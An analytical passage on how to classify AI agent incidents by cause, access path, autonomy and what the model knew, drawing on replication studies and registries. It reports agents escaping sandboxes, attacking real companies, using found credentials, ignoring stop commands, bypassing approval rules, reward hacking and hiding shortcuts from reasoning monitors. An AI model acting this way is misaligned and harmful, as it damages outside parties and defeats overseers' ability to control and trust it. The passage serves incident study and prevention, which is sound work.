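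Treating the event as an ordinary breach also has a practical drawback. The system owner can repair the weakness the agent used, but it can't see the prompt, the sandbox or the model's training. If the record contains only what the owner can see, nobody learns how to stop the same agent from entering another system.

One possible reply draws on Lewis Silkin, another law firm, which distinguishes "AI-powered cyber incidents", in which AI makes an attacker more capable, from "AI cyber incidents", in which the model or agent itself causes the incident. Both are still cyber incidents, so the owner can respond in the usual way, and the kind of intruder can be recorded separately.

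This answers the objection about attackers fairly well, but not the one about missing information, which only the operator can supply. Victims can also find the distinction hard to make, as WorkOS did when it mistook a researcher's agent for part of a deliberate attack.

### Where the views part

The three views differ on what caused the access, how far the model acted independently and knowingly, and what counts as harm.

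| Point | Operational failure | Model misconduct | A breach like any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A faulty set-up, a misleading prompt and missing checks | The model's choice of means that its task did not allow | The operator's agent, together with any weakness in the owner's defences |
| Autonomy and knowledge | The model followed its task under a false belief | The model crossed a boundary that it had recognised, or should have | Relevant mainly to what the operator could have foreseen |
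| Harm | The damage that outsiders suffered | That damage, and the danger it reveals from later models | The entry itself, the loss of data and the cost of responding |

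## Classifying by cause

If a form has only one space for "root cause", whoever fills it in has to choose between the test set-up and the model. The Next Web chose the set-up, describing Anthropic's four incidents as a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four separate model failures. Anthropic's September assessment names both, calling the configuration error the "proximate cause" and saying it exposed a "second failure", the models' misaligned behaviour.

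Naming more than one cause is more accurate, because most of the reported cases needed a path into someone else's system, a task that gave the agent a reason to use it, and a model that did so. Opus 4.7, for example, had an open internet connection throughout its run but attacked the real company only after failing to find the flag. The labels "open connection", "unsolved task" and "reckless model" are all accurate for this case, but each omits something people would need to know to prevent another.

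### Five kinds of path

The path is the easiest part to classify because investigators can usually establish it from network records and permissions, without deciding what the model believed. The reported cases involve five kinds of path.

| Kind of path | What it means | Example | What would help to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeated barrier | A control exists, and the agent exploits a flaw to get past it | OpenAI's agents and the package server | Repairing the flaw; giving sandboxes no shared services |
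| Barrier left open | The operator believes a control exists, but it doesn't | Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | Testing the barrier before each run |
| Permission drawn too widely | The operator knowingly allows more than the task needs | AISI's agents on the open internet | Allowing only the sites that the task needs |
| Permitted access used out of scope | The task needs the access, but the agent uses it for something else | The Medicare portal | Making the agent stop when a site refuses a request |
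| Credential held or found | The agent enters with a password, key or token that nobody gave it for that purpose | The OpenAI agent that used a stranger's Hugging Face credential in May | Keeping credentials out of reach; cancelling exposed ones |

In July, Anthropic stressed the difference between a defeated barrier and an open one. The difference matters because getting past a working control takes effort, and that effort is some evidence about the model. An agent can go through an open connection without noticing that it has left the exercise.

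An over-wide permission is easy to confuse with permitted access used out of scope, since the operator has allowed the agent online in both cases. The permission is over-wide if the operator could have narrowed it and still run the task. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, so AISI could have limited them to the sites that supply tools. An agent that has to find statistics on live websites needs much broader access.

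Many cases involve one path out of the operator's sandbox and another into the owner's system. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier to get out and used exposed credentials to get into Hugging Face. Mythos 5 got out through an open connection and used a leaked credential to get into a security company's database. In the WorkOS case, only the way in has been made public. A record should list both paths, because the operator has to fix the way out and the system owner the way in.

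The kind of path a model used doesn't determine whether its access was unauthorised. For example, Kimi K3 used a permission that Frontier had made too broad, but it apparently downloaded only public files.

### System, context and cognition

The path shows how an agent got in, but not why it tried. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for the wider question. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a crash back from the pilot's error to the working conditions and management decisions behind it. Their version sorts the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups:

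- **System factors** stay the same wherever the agent runs. They include its training data and feedback, the methods that developers used to train it, its standing instructions and its scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular run. They include the wording of the task, the tools the agent has and the information it finds.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry the action out.

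Cognitive errors come last in the chain and arise from the system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

The framework explains the Opus 4.7 case more fully than any single label. The open connection, the similar company name and the missing statement of scope are contextual factors. The model noticed that the company was real, so it made no error of observation. It erred in understanding, because it assumed that anything it could reach under that name was part of the exercise, and in decision-making, because it hardly considered whether it had permission. System factors would include whatever in its training made it inclined to continue.

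The false statement that the environment was offline is harder to classify, because an evaluation prompt can be both a standing instruction, which is a system factor, and the definition of a task, which is a contextual factor. Ezell and colleagues expect such overlaps and advise analysts to use the category that best helps them find a correction.

#### The evidence each group needs

Each group of factors calls for different evidence, and outsiders rarely have much of it.

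| Group | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| System factors | Standing instructions, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, and a log of changes to the model and its training |
| Contextual factors | The user's prompts, the outside information the agent read, and details of its tools, such as their permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive errors | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

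The model's written reasoning and actions are relevant to all three groups. Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a trick that got Microsoft's Copilot to reveal private information, as an example of missing evidence. The public advisories show that Copilot's filters did not stop the hidden instructions, but not whether Copilot mistook those instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Each would need a different fix. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning.

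Evidence about system factors is the hardest for outsiders to get, as Mythos 5 illustrates. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one of them with tasks that taught it to respect boundaries, for example impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which its employees found more usable. Anthropic now considers the removal of those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

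A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Nobody outside the company could have learned this from the incident's transcript. Anthropic still did not find a definitive root cause of the biased reasoning.

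### Testing a cause by removing it

The framework of Ezell and colleagues produces hypotheses about causes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test them. The paper's system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to collect public incident reports and rebuild the incidents offline with invented data. Each rebuilt incident has a matched control, a second version that lacks only the reported cause. The researchers then run current models on both versions and compare how often harm occurs.

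They use "hazard" for the feature of the agent's environment that was blamed for the incident, whereas the OECD uses it for an event. In the report on the Replit deletion, for example, the hazard was a database that development work shared with the live site. In the rebuilt version, the user asks the agent to repair a search function, and if the agent checks its work by running the project's tests, it erases live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

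For a given model, the researchers define the effect of the hazard as a difference between two probabilities:

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here h is the harm, H is the hazard and ¬H is its absence. The "do" means the experimenters put the hazard in place or remove it themselves, instead of comparing cases that happened to have it with cases that didn't. If τ is 0, the hazard makes no difference. If τ is 1, harm always occurs with the hazard and never without it.

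The difference is a fair estimate of the hazard's effect if harm is possible in the incident version and impossible in the control, and the two versions differ only in the hazard. For the result to apply to the original event, an ordinary way of doing the task must also lead to the hazard, and every element must come from the report or a primary source, with neutral defaults for missing details. Code determines whether harm occurred by inspecting the final state of files, accounts and messages.

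#### What the replications found

The researchers used 253 reports to build 108 replications of 96 incidents. They ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, normally three times in each version. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the control sessions.

The 18% to 33% rate is more useful than the low control rate because it measures how often current models cause the harm when they have the opportunity. In a valid control, even a deliberately reckless agent can't cause the harm, so a rate near zero mostly confirms that the controls worked.

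Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, but this figure includes later attempts with older or weaker models and with adjusted versions. In the main runs, at least one of the five current models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%. Older or weaker models then reproduced the harm in 23 more without any adjustment. Those 23 are probably better described as mistakes that current models no longer make.

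The researchers also looked for the causes of individual failures. They took 208 harmful sessions, returned each to its first harmful step and had the same model choose again five times. Then they repeated this with one thing changed, such as removing the task's request for that step, pointing out the hazard or restating a rule. They counted the changed element as a cause if the change at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

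At least one cause was identified in 118 sessions, and 62 of these had more than one. The most common causes were that the task asked for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent never saw the hazard (53). In another 42 sessions, the agent saw the hazard and went ahead anyway, and none of the changes halved the harm. With only five repeats, a change needed a very large effect to count as a cause, so more sessions may have had several causes.

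### Root-cause labels

Wang and colleagues gave every incident a single root-cause label before rebuilding any of them. They used nine labels for the 199 incidents that qualified for replication.

| Label | Incidents | Why the agent's action caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | 82 | It obeyed text from a web page, email or similar source |
| Unchecked authority | 27 | It took a major step without the confirmation or limit that people would normally require |
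| Goal overreach | 27 | It left its scope, tampered with tests or a shutdown, or escaped a sandbox |
| Wrong target | 25 | It acted on the wrong system, file, recipient or amount |
| Untrusted component | 21 | A tool or package was malicious, or changed after approval |
| Instruction disregard | 8 | It broke an explicit rule |
| Fabrication | 6 | It stated something false, and someone relied on it |
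| Failure escalation | 2 | Its attempt to recover from an error did the damage |
| Manipulation | 1 | A person or another agent persuaded or pressured it |

Two further labels cover cases where the vendor's infrastructure failed and cases where the agent did what a malicious owner wanted. The researchers excluded both kinds of case from the replications because the agent had made no harmful decision of its own.

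When several causes applied, the labellers chose the one closest to the agent's decision. This makes the labels more consistent but deliberately leaves out earlier causes, which is a serious limitation for tests that went wrong. Of the 30 incidents in developers' evaluation environments, 21 are labelled "goal overreach", which could cover both an agent that broke out of a sandbox and one that went through an open connection. Opus 4.7's attack also fits "wrong target", since the model attacked a real company instead of a fictional one.

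#### How far labellers agree

Two AI models from different companies labelled each incident on six points, and a third model settled their disagreements. Wang and colleagues measured the first two models' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa ranged from 0.65, for whether a decision by the agent had caused the harm, to 0.88, for the kind of adversary involved, if any.

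That low value concerns the point on which the operational and misconduct views differ. Agreement is still considerably better than chance, but a catalogue that relied on this label alone would misplace a fair number of cases. In a separate check, the third model relabelled 72 incidents without seeing the earlier answers, and its root-cause label differed in 17 of them, nearly a quarter.

Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. Most often, the agent had acted on the wrong target or used unrestricted authority. By contrast, 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on AI products involved an adversary. Public reports are not a random sample, so the true share of incidents without an attacker may differ, but these figures are still a good reason not to build a classification around an attacker's methods.

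#### Allowing more than one label

A simple improvement is to allow several labels per incident. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, an update to the technology company's classification of AI risks, labels the Hugging Face intrusion as both reward hacking and "excessive agency", meaning that the agents went beyond their authority. Cisco also distinguishes an agent that changes its own goal from one pushed towards a new goal by something outside it, because these failures need different defences.

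That separation is hard to apply when agents influence each other. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack after reading what others had posted on a message board. Cisco classes a new goal that arrives through a tool's response as an outside push, so an agent that joined because of the board might count as pushed, even though no outsider had directed the group. The classification depends on whether the record describes one agent or all of them.

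### The Medicare replication

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the Medicare case. In their version, the browser has a saved sign-in that opens a restricted area of the statistics portal. The five models used it in 14 of 15 sessions and entered the restricted area in none of the 30 control sessions. The estimated effect is therefore:

14/15 − 0/30 = 0.93 − 0 = 0.93

The figure pools three sessions from each of five models, so it is not a precise rate for any of them. The researchers later ran 30 more sessions with one model, GPT-5.6-luna, which entered the restricted area in 21 of them and in none of 60 control sessions, a difference of 70 percentage points. The hazard had a clear effect in both sets of runs, but the size of the effect varied with the model and the sample.

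The result is good evidence that several companies' models will use a sign-in they happen to have, even when the task doesn't call for it. It is much weaker evidence about what happened on 18 June. The public accounts describe an agent that got round repeated refusals. If that agent had no saved sign-in, it misused its permitted access in some other way, and the replication tested a different cause, the use of a credential that an agent holds.

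Other gaps affect replications in general. Wang and colleagues can't see the company's logs, and reports seldom give the model's version, its instructions or what it had read before the harmful step. A successful replication shows that this kind of hazard can produce this kind of harm in current models, but not that the hazard caused the original incident or how likely the original agent was to act as it did. A failed replication doesn't show that the report was wrong.

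The length of the replications is also a problem for the cases in this reference. They allow at most 10 to 26 turns, depending on the type of task, whereas Anthropic's models worked for 10 to 34 hours. The researchers could not reproduce three incidents from model evaluations with any model. They explain that nothing in the rebuilt tasks gave the agent a reason to take the harmful step, such as reaching a machine outside the test. Hours of failure might give an agent such a reason, but the replications are too short to test this.

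#### The first step of the Hugging Face intrusion

For the Hugging Face case, Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the agents' first contact with each other, because an offline test could not include the flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and gave half of them a task they couldn't finish. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents asked for help on it. When the file listed a read-only copy instead, none of 70 agents posted.

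In other runs, the prompt forbade messages to other agents, but 39 of 50 stuck agents posted anyway. These runs also included a sentence about scoring that isn't in the original report, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the result shows that an instruction may fail where removing the path works. It is also a reason not to generalise from Opus 4.7, which obeyed the operator's prohibition in every replay.

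### Anthropic's first incident with one thing changed

One can also ask whether the harm from Opus 4.7's attack on the real company would have occurred without a particular cause. Nobody has recreated the whole run with each cause removed, but Anthropic has published evidence about the effects of several changes.

The attack would almost certainly not have happened without the open connection. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. A little doubt remains because a motivated agent may look for a way out. In a later set of simulated coding tasks that agents could not complete inside their sandbox, Opus 4.7 tried to cross the boundary in 48% of runs, though these attempts did not necessarily succeed.

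Whether an accurate prompt would have changed the outcome depends on its content. In July Anthropic thought that telling the models they had internet access might have changed their behaviour. The replays suggest that a statement of scope would have worked better for Opus 4.7. But the prohibition in the replays came shortly before the attack, whereas an instruction at the start of the run would have come about 1,800 actions before the model found the company. Mythos 5 often ignored a similar reminder after only three turns.

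**With a different model,** the attack would have been less likely. Anthropic gave several models the transcript up to the point where Opus 4.7 found the company, and recorded whether each held back on its next turn. Opus 4.7 did so about 17% of the time, compared with nearly half for Opus 5 and about 82% for Mythos 5.1. The experiment covers only one turn and starts from Opus 4.7's actions, so it doesn't measure how likely a whole run is to end safely, but it does show that models can behave differently in the same set-up.

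The task and the company's name belong on the list too. If the model had found the flag on its intended target, it would have had no reason to search further, and if the fictional company had had a distinctive name, the model would probably not have chosen this real one. Closing the connection would have been the surest way to prevent the attack, but several of the other changes might also have worked.

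### Joint causes, and how to apportion them

The set-up and the model's conduct are therefore joint causes in most of these cases. Opus 4.7 could not have reached the user's account without the open connection, but the connection didn't make it delete the account. Evidence of a fault in either the set-up or the model's conduct does not rule out a fault in the other.

Blame often can't be divided by percentage among joint causes. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag exercise, the rate of severely harmful action was 82% for Mythos 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Suppose, for illustration, that a solvable task in a properly isolated environment would have reduced both rates to zero. Fixing the set-up would then lower Mythos 5's rate by 82 percentage points, and replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would lower it by 49. These add up to 131 points, more than the original 82, because either change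 would prevent much of the same harm.

It is more useful to ask how much each change would reduce the harm if everything else stayed the same. Wang and colleagues found that differences between replications account for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models for only 2%. These shares seem to favour the set-up, but they depend on the researchers' choice of 108 very different situations and five widely used commercial models. Differences between models could have accounted for a larger share if the researchers had tested a wider range of them.

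Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack supports this. None of the eight production models tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in ways that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. The situation was the same, so the difference comes from training.

The best evidence of how much the set-up and the model each contributed to an incident would come from running the whole task from the beginning with a faulty and a sound set-up, testing a more and a less restrained model in each. Nobody has published this comparison for any of the reported incidents, perhaps because it would need many runs and a single run can take more than a day.

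Experiments of this kind also need someone to examine why the model acted. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone doesn't establish misalignment, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly turned up benign explanations. Anthropic's closer study had the opposite result, reaching a less benign explanation than its first. Investigators therefore shouldn't assume in advance whether further study will find misalignment or a benign explanation.

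According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, preferably by independent researchers. The investigators would ask what motivated the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which can help show whether the models behaved similarly elsewhere. It also gives METR access to employees, who may share confidential information. They may be able to explain how a test that Anthropic believed was offline came to have an internet connection, which experiments on the models cannot reveal.

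## Classifying by autonomy and by what the model knew

People call an attack autonomous either because the AI did most of the work or because it chose the target. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for an espionage campaign in which people chose the targets and the model carried out most of the intrusion. In 2026 Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had chosen without human involvement. The label "highly autonomous" would fit both cases, so it would not show who chose the target.

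### Six questions about autonomy

A record can keep such cases apart by asking six narrower questions:

- Who set the goal?
- Who chose the target?
- Who chose the method?
- How many steps did the agent take without a person's approval?
- Did several agents work together, and did a person arrange it?
- Who or what stopped the activity?

| Question | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Hugging Face intrusion |
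|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | People | Testers, who asked for a flag | Testers, who asked for a flag | OpenAI set a benchmark; agents added the aim of learning about the scorer |
| Target | People | The model | Chance: whoever installed its package | The agents |
| Method | Mostly the model | The model | The model | The agents |
| Steps without approval | Hours of work between approvals | The whole run | The whole run, nearly 1,900 actions | The whole run |
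| Cooperation | Yes, in groups that people set up | None | None | Yes, about 700 agents, without permission |
| Stopped by | Anthropic, which banned the accounts | The company's system, which stopped responding | A time limit, after PyPI had removed the package | Hugging Face, which shut out the last agents |

The model was free to choose its method in every column, so the question about method is the least useful for telling these cases apart. The questions about the target and about approval are the most useful.

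### A campaign that people directed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the contrasting case. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to groups of Claude instances.

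People supplied the targets and approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go further, and the final choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts as it identified them over the following ten days.

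Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but doesn't explain how it got a percentage from them. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so its estimate may leave out human planning and checking done elsewhere. The group probably did a good deal of checking, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them.

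Even if the estimate is right, it measures how much of the work people did, not how much control they had. The 10–20% attributed to people included deciding whom to attack and what to steal. A record that gave only the percentage would make the campaign look much more like the test incidents than it was.

### The registry's four levels

The Agent Incident Registry rates autonomy on a single scale, using the most independent action the agent took and ignoring what the vendor says about the product. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They included a record only if they could retrieve a supporting source and quote it.

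| Level | What distinguishes it | Boundary example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The system acts during a request from a user and has no continuing task of its own | Copilot in the EchoLeak case, which retrieved a malicious email while answering a user |
| Approval-gated | A consequential action or tool connection needs explicit confirmation | None; the rule alone defines this level |
| Semi-autonomous | The agent takes consequential steps without approval for each, within a task that a user delegated | Replit's agent, which deleted a live database |
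| Fully autonomous | The agent keeps running, and no person checks its actions as it takes them | Remoteli, a bot that monitored incoming text and published posts |

The test incidents fall between the last two levels. Opus 4.7 was working on a task that somebody had given it, like Replit's agent, but it ran for hours with nobody checking, like the posting bot. Two careful coders could disagree about which level applies. Kumar and colleagues report no measure of agreement for the registry's labels, because one person assigned them and the second, who reviewed them all, could see the first one's answers. They do flag 113 records, nearly a quarter, in which the part the AI played is debatable.

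### Why the harm figures don't measure the effect of autonomy

A generative AI system itself acted in 336 of the records. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. The share rises with autonomy, from 8% for both assistants and approval-gated systems to 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

The share of records with realised harm depends heavily on how the events came to light, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem that autonomy makes agents more harmful. The table gives the number of records with realised harm out of the total in each group.

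| How the event came to light | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an adversary | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
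| All records | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |

Harm is common in the first two rows at every level of autonomy and rare in the next two, disclosures and demonstrations. These two categories make up 92% of the records on assistants but only 44% of those on fully autonomous agents. Much of the difference in harm between the two groups therefore comes from what researchers chose to study and publish. One research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Excluding that site raises the overall share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%.

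Kumar and colleagues also calculated what the shares would be if every level had the same mix of sources. For each level, the method multiplies the harm rate in each row by that row's share of the whole catalogue, then adds the results. The full catalogue has 110 records of events in the wild, 92 failures without an adversary, 199 disclosures and 86 demonstrations. With the rates from the table, the sum for fully autonomous agents is:

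(110/487 × 17/17) + (92/487 × 13/16) + (199/487 × 1/20) + (86/487 × 1/6) ≈ 0.43

The same calculation gives 35% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated systems and 33% for semi-autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues calculated their rates from all 487 records instead of these 336, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in order of increasing autonomy. On either basis, the rate no longer rises steadily with autonomy.

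This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless, because if more autonomous agents cause more of the accidents and attacks in the first two rows, the adjustment removes that real effect along with the distortion. The approval-gated figure is especially weak because it relies on one or two records in each of those rows. Measuring the effect of autonomy would require comparable systems that differ in autonomy, or at least a count of how many agents run at each level and how often they fail, and the registry has neither.

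### What people could still see, stop and undo

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built the replications, judge an agent's autonomy by the role of the people around it in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They took 695 incidents from two public catalogues, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, as they stood on 17 June 2026, about a month before OpenAI's first disclosure. They coded autonomy as low if a user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and as high if the agent took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or watched. They coded autonomy as low in 453 incidents and high in 242.

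They also developed 12 kinds of failure from the incidents. One incident can belong to several.

| Failure | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **While the agent works** | | |
| People don't know that it is an AI, or what its role is | 88 | 25 |
| People can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| People can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| People can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
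| It goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| **Once something is wrong** | | |
| Nobody notices the error before it has effects | 152 | 38 |
| The failure is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over control fails | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or repair the result | 42 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | |
| Its behaviour drifts from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
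| Old permissions extend to new activities | 44 | 28 |
| People become unhealthily dependent on it | 54 | 5 |

All 12 failures occur at both levels, but their form tends to change with autonomy, since a mistaken answer can be corrected but an action may already have changed someone's files or accounts. The contrast is clearest when there is too little time to intervene. In one such case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

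That example is a reason to record how long an agent acted without approval as well as how many steps it took. An attentive operator has plenty of chances to step in during nearly 1,900 actions over many hours, but none during a few commands that take nine seconds.

An approval step may also protect less than a record of it suggests. In December 2025 an Amazon engineer assigned the company's Kiro agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access. It got past a rule that two people must sign off changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang, Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent can skip a checkpoint, that the one dangerous operation may lack a checkpoint, and that people can come to approve everything without looking.

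Stopping an agent can be just as uncertain. A Meta employee repeatedly told an agent to stop deleting emails from her inbox, but it kept going. By the time she got to her computer and ended the process, it had deleted more than 200. In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place. The stranger had never used the agent and had no way to stop it. The organisations in the test incidents were in much the same position.

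According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, neither catalogue records the level of autonomy, the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, or whether there was a checkpoint. This is a strong argument for asking the six questions, though they may be hard to answer from public reports. The team used only two levels of autonomy because the reports seldom gave enough detail for more. Two coders working independently on 139 incidents agreed almost completely on the level (kappa 0.95). But the "high" group includes both agents whose plans a person approved and agents whose results a person saw only afterwards.

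Some of the difference between autonomy levels reflects the difference between older and newer products, because the incidents run from 2016 to 2026 and most of those at high autonomy are recent. The taxonomy also leaves out failures that happen entirely among agents, so it would exclude the early messages between OpenAI's agents.

### Benign and malicious operators

The question of who set the goal has a companion, which is whether that person wanted the harm. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, make this their first division. A malicious operator uses the agent to cause harm, while a benign operator does not seek the harm. They then sort intentional harm by its target, such as computer systems, individuals or other AI systems, and unintentional harm by its source:

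- **The agent:** it misreads its goal, for example, or adopts a harmful intermediate one.
- **The operator:** someone sets the agent up wrongly or gives it too broad a task.
- **The environment:** something the agent reads redirects it.

The espionage campaign had a malicious operator, and the developers' test incidents had benign ones. "Benign" describes only what the operator wanted, and Chocron and colleagues leave open whether a benign operator is responsible for the result. The law's distinctions between intention, recklessness and negligence are finer than the one between malicious and benign.

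As with root causes, a record should allow more than one of these sources, because Opus 4.7's attack involved failures by both the operator and the agent.

A separate category for harm without malice is still useful, because security tests often overlook such cases. Of the registry's 92 failures without an adversary, 87 caused actual harm. By contrast, an attacker plants an instruction in all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark that Kumar and colleagues compared with the registry.

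Outsiders often can't tell who the operator is or which kind of operator they are dealing with. Chocron and colleagues point out that in the Hugging Face intrusion, nothing in the attack traffic gave the company a standard way to identify OpenAI. They propose that an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, place distinctive content where the agent will read it. The model's host would then search a short period of its logs for that content to find the account.

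This could show whose agent it was, but only if the model runs on a vendor's servers. An open-weight model on the operator's own machines would leave no such log. Finding the account also wouldn't establish what its owner wanted, as the WorkOS breach showed.

### Grading what the model knew

What the operator wanted and what the model knew can come apart. In the espionage campaign, the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They also gave it tasks that looked harmless one at a time. The operators were malicious and the model was misled. In the Opus 4.7 case, the operator meant no harm, and the model recognised that it was attacking a real company. A record therefore needs a separate entry for the model's knowledge, and four grades cover most of the possibilities:

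- **Unaware:** the model did not consider that the system might be real and outside its task.
- **Suspected:** it considered this but left the question open or talked itself out of it.
- **Recognised and stopped:** it concluded that the system was off limits and ended the attack.
- **Recognised and continued:** it reached that conclusion and carried on.

The phrase "real and outside its task" combines two facts that a record should grade separately. As the Claude cases show, a model can know that a system is real without realising that its access is unauthorised.

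| Model | Did it know the system was real? | Did it know it lacked permission? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised | Apparently unaware; it assumed the company was in scope | Continued |
| Mythos 5 | Suspected, then dismissed | Knew that the action would be wrong if the internet was real | Continued |
| Internal research model | Suspected and dismissed; recognised much later | Recognised at the same point | Broke in, then stopped |

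A scale based only on whether a model recognised that the systems were real would class Opus 4.7 as "recognised and continued". It would put the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the same class, even though they had written that it was out of bounds, whereas Opus 4.7 apparently had not recognised the limit of its permission. The OpenAI agents' case is more worrying, because telling them where their permission ended would not obviously have helped.

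**Mythos 5** is harder to grade because what it appeared to know changed during the run. Anthropic stopped the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the harmful package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Late in the run, the software condensed the model's record of its earlier work, and the figure jumped back to about 40%.

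The answers also depended on the apparent audience. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. When it admitted some chance of real harm and they asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. "Suspected and continued" seems the fairest grade, with a note that the suspicion was strongest just after the model chose its plan.

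**The internal research model** looks best if the record keeps only its final grade, "recognised and stopped". But it had broken into the company's system hundreds of actions earlier, after a long investigation in which it wrongly decided that the internet was a replica. When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% for the model itself during the run.

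Recognising that a target was real did affect this model's behaviour. When Anthropic replayed the end of the run, the model always stopped if its reasoning included a statement that the target was real, and never stopped if the researchers instead gave the company a fictitious name. Its answers to hypothetical questions were less reliable for predicting what it would do. In 225 of 300 answers it indicated that it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those 225 it then carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing its plans.

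A useful record would therefore grade what the model knew both at entry and at the end. When the research model broke in, it had suspected the truth but dismissed it, and it recognised the truth only afterwards. The grade at entry helps explain why the access happened, and the later grade helps explain why it ended.

### How far reasoning can support a grade

Wang, Zhu and colleagues based their categories on observable evidence in the source reports, without inferring intentions or mental states. That is sensible for a catalogue built from news stories, but leaving out what the model knew would lose too much in cases where a developer has studied the run closely. Anthropic's replays, for example, suggest different fixes for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.

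The grades still rely heavily on what models write while they work, and training can change what they write. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

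An explicit statement is better evidence of what a model knew than silence. If an agent writes that a system is out of bounds and enters it anyway, a coder has good grounds for "recognised and continued". If the reasoning never mentions whether the system is out of bounds, the model may have been unaware, or it may have left its doubts unwritten, so coders should be more reluctant to give "unaware" than any other grade.

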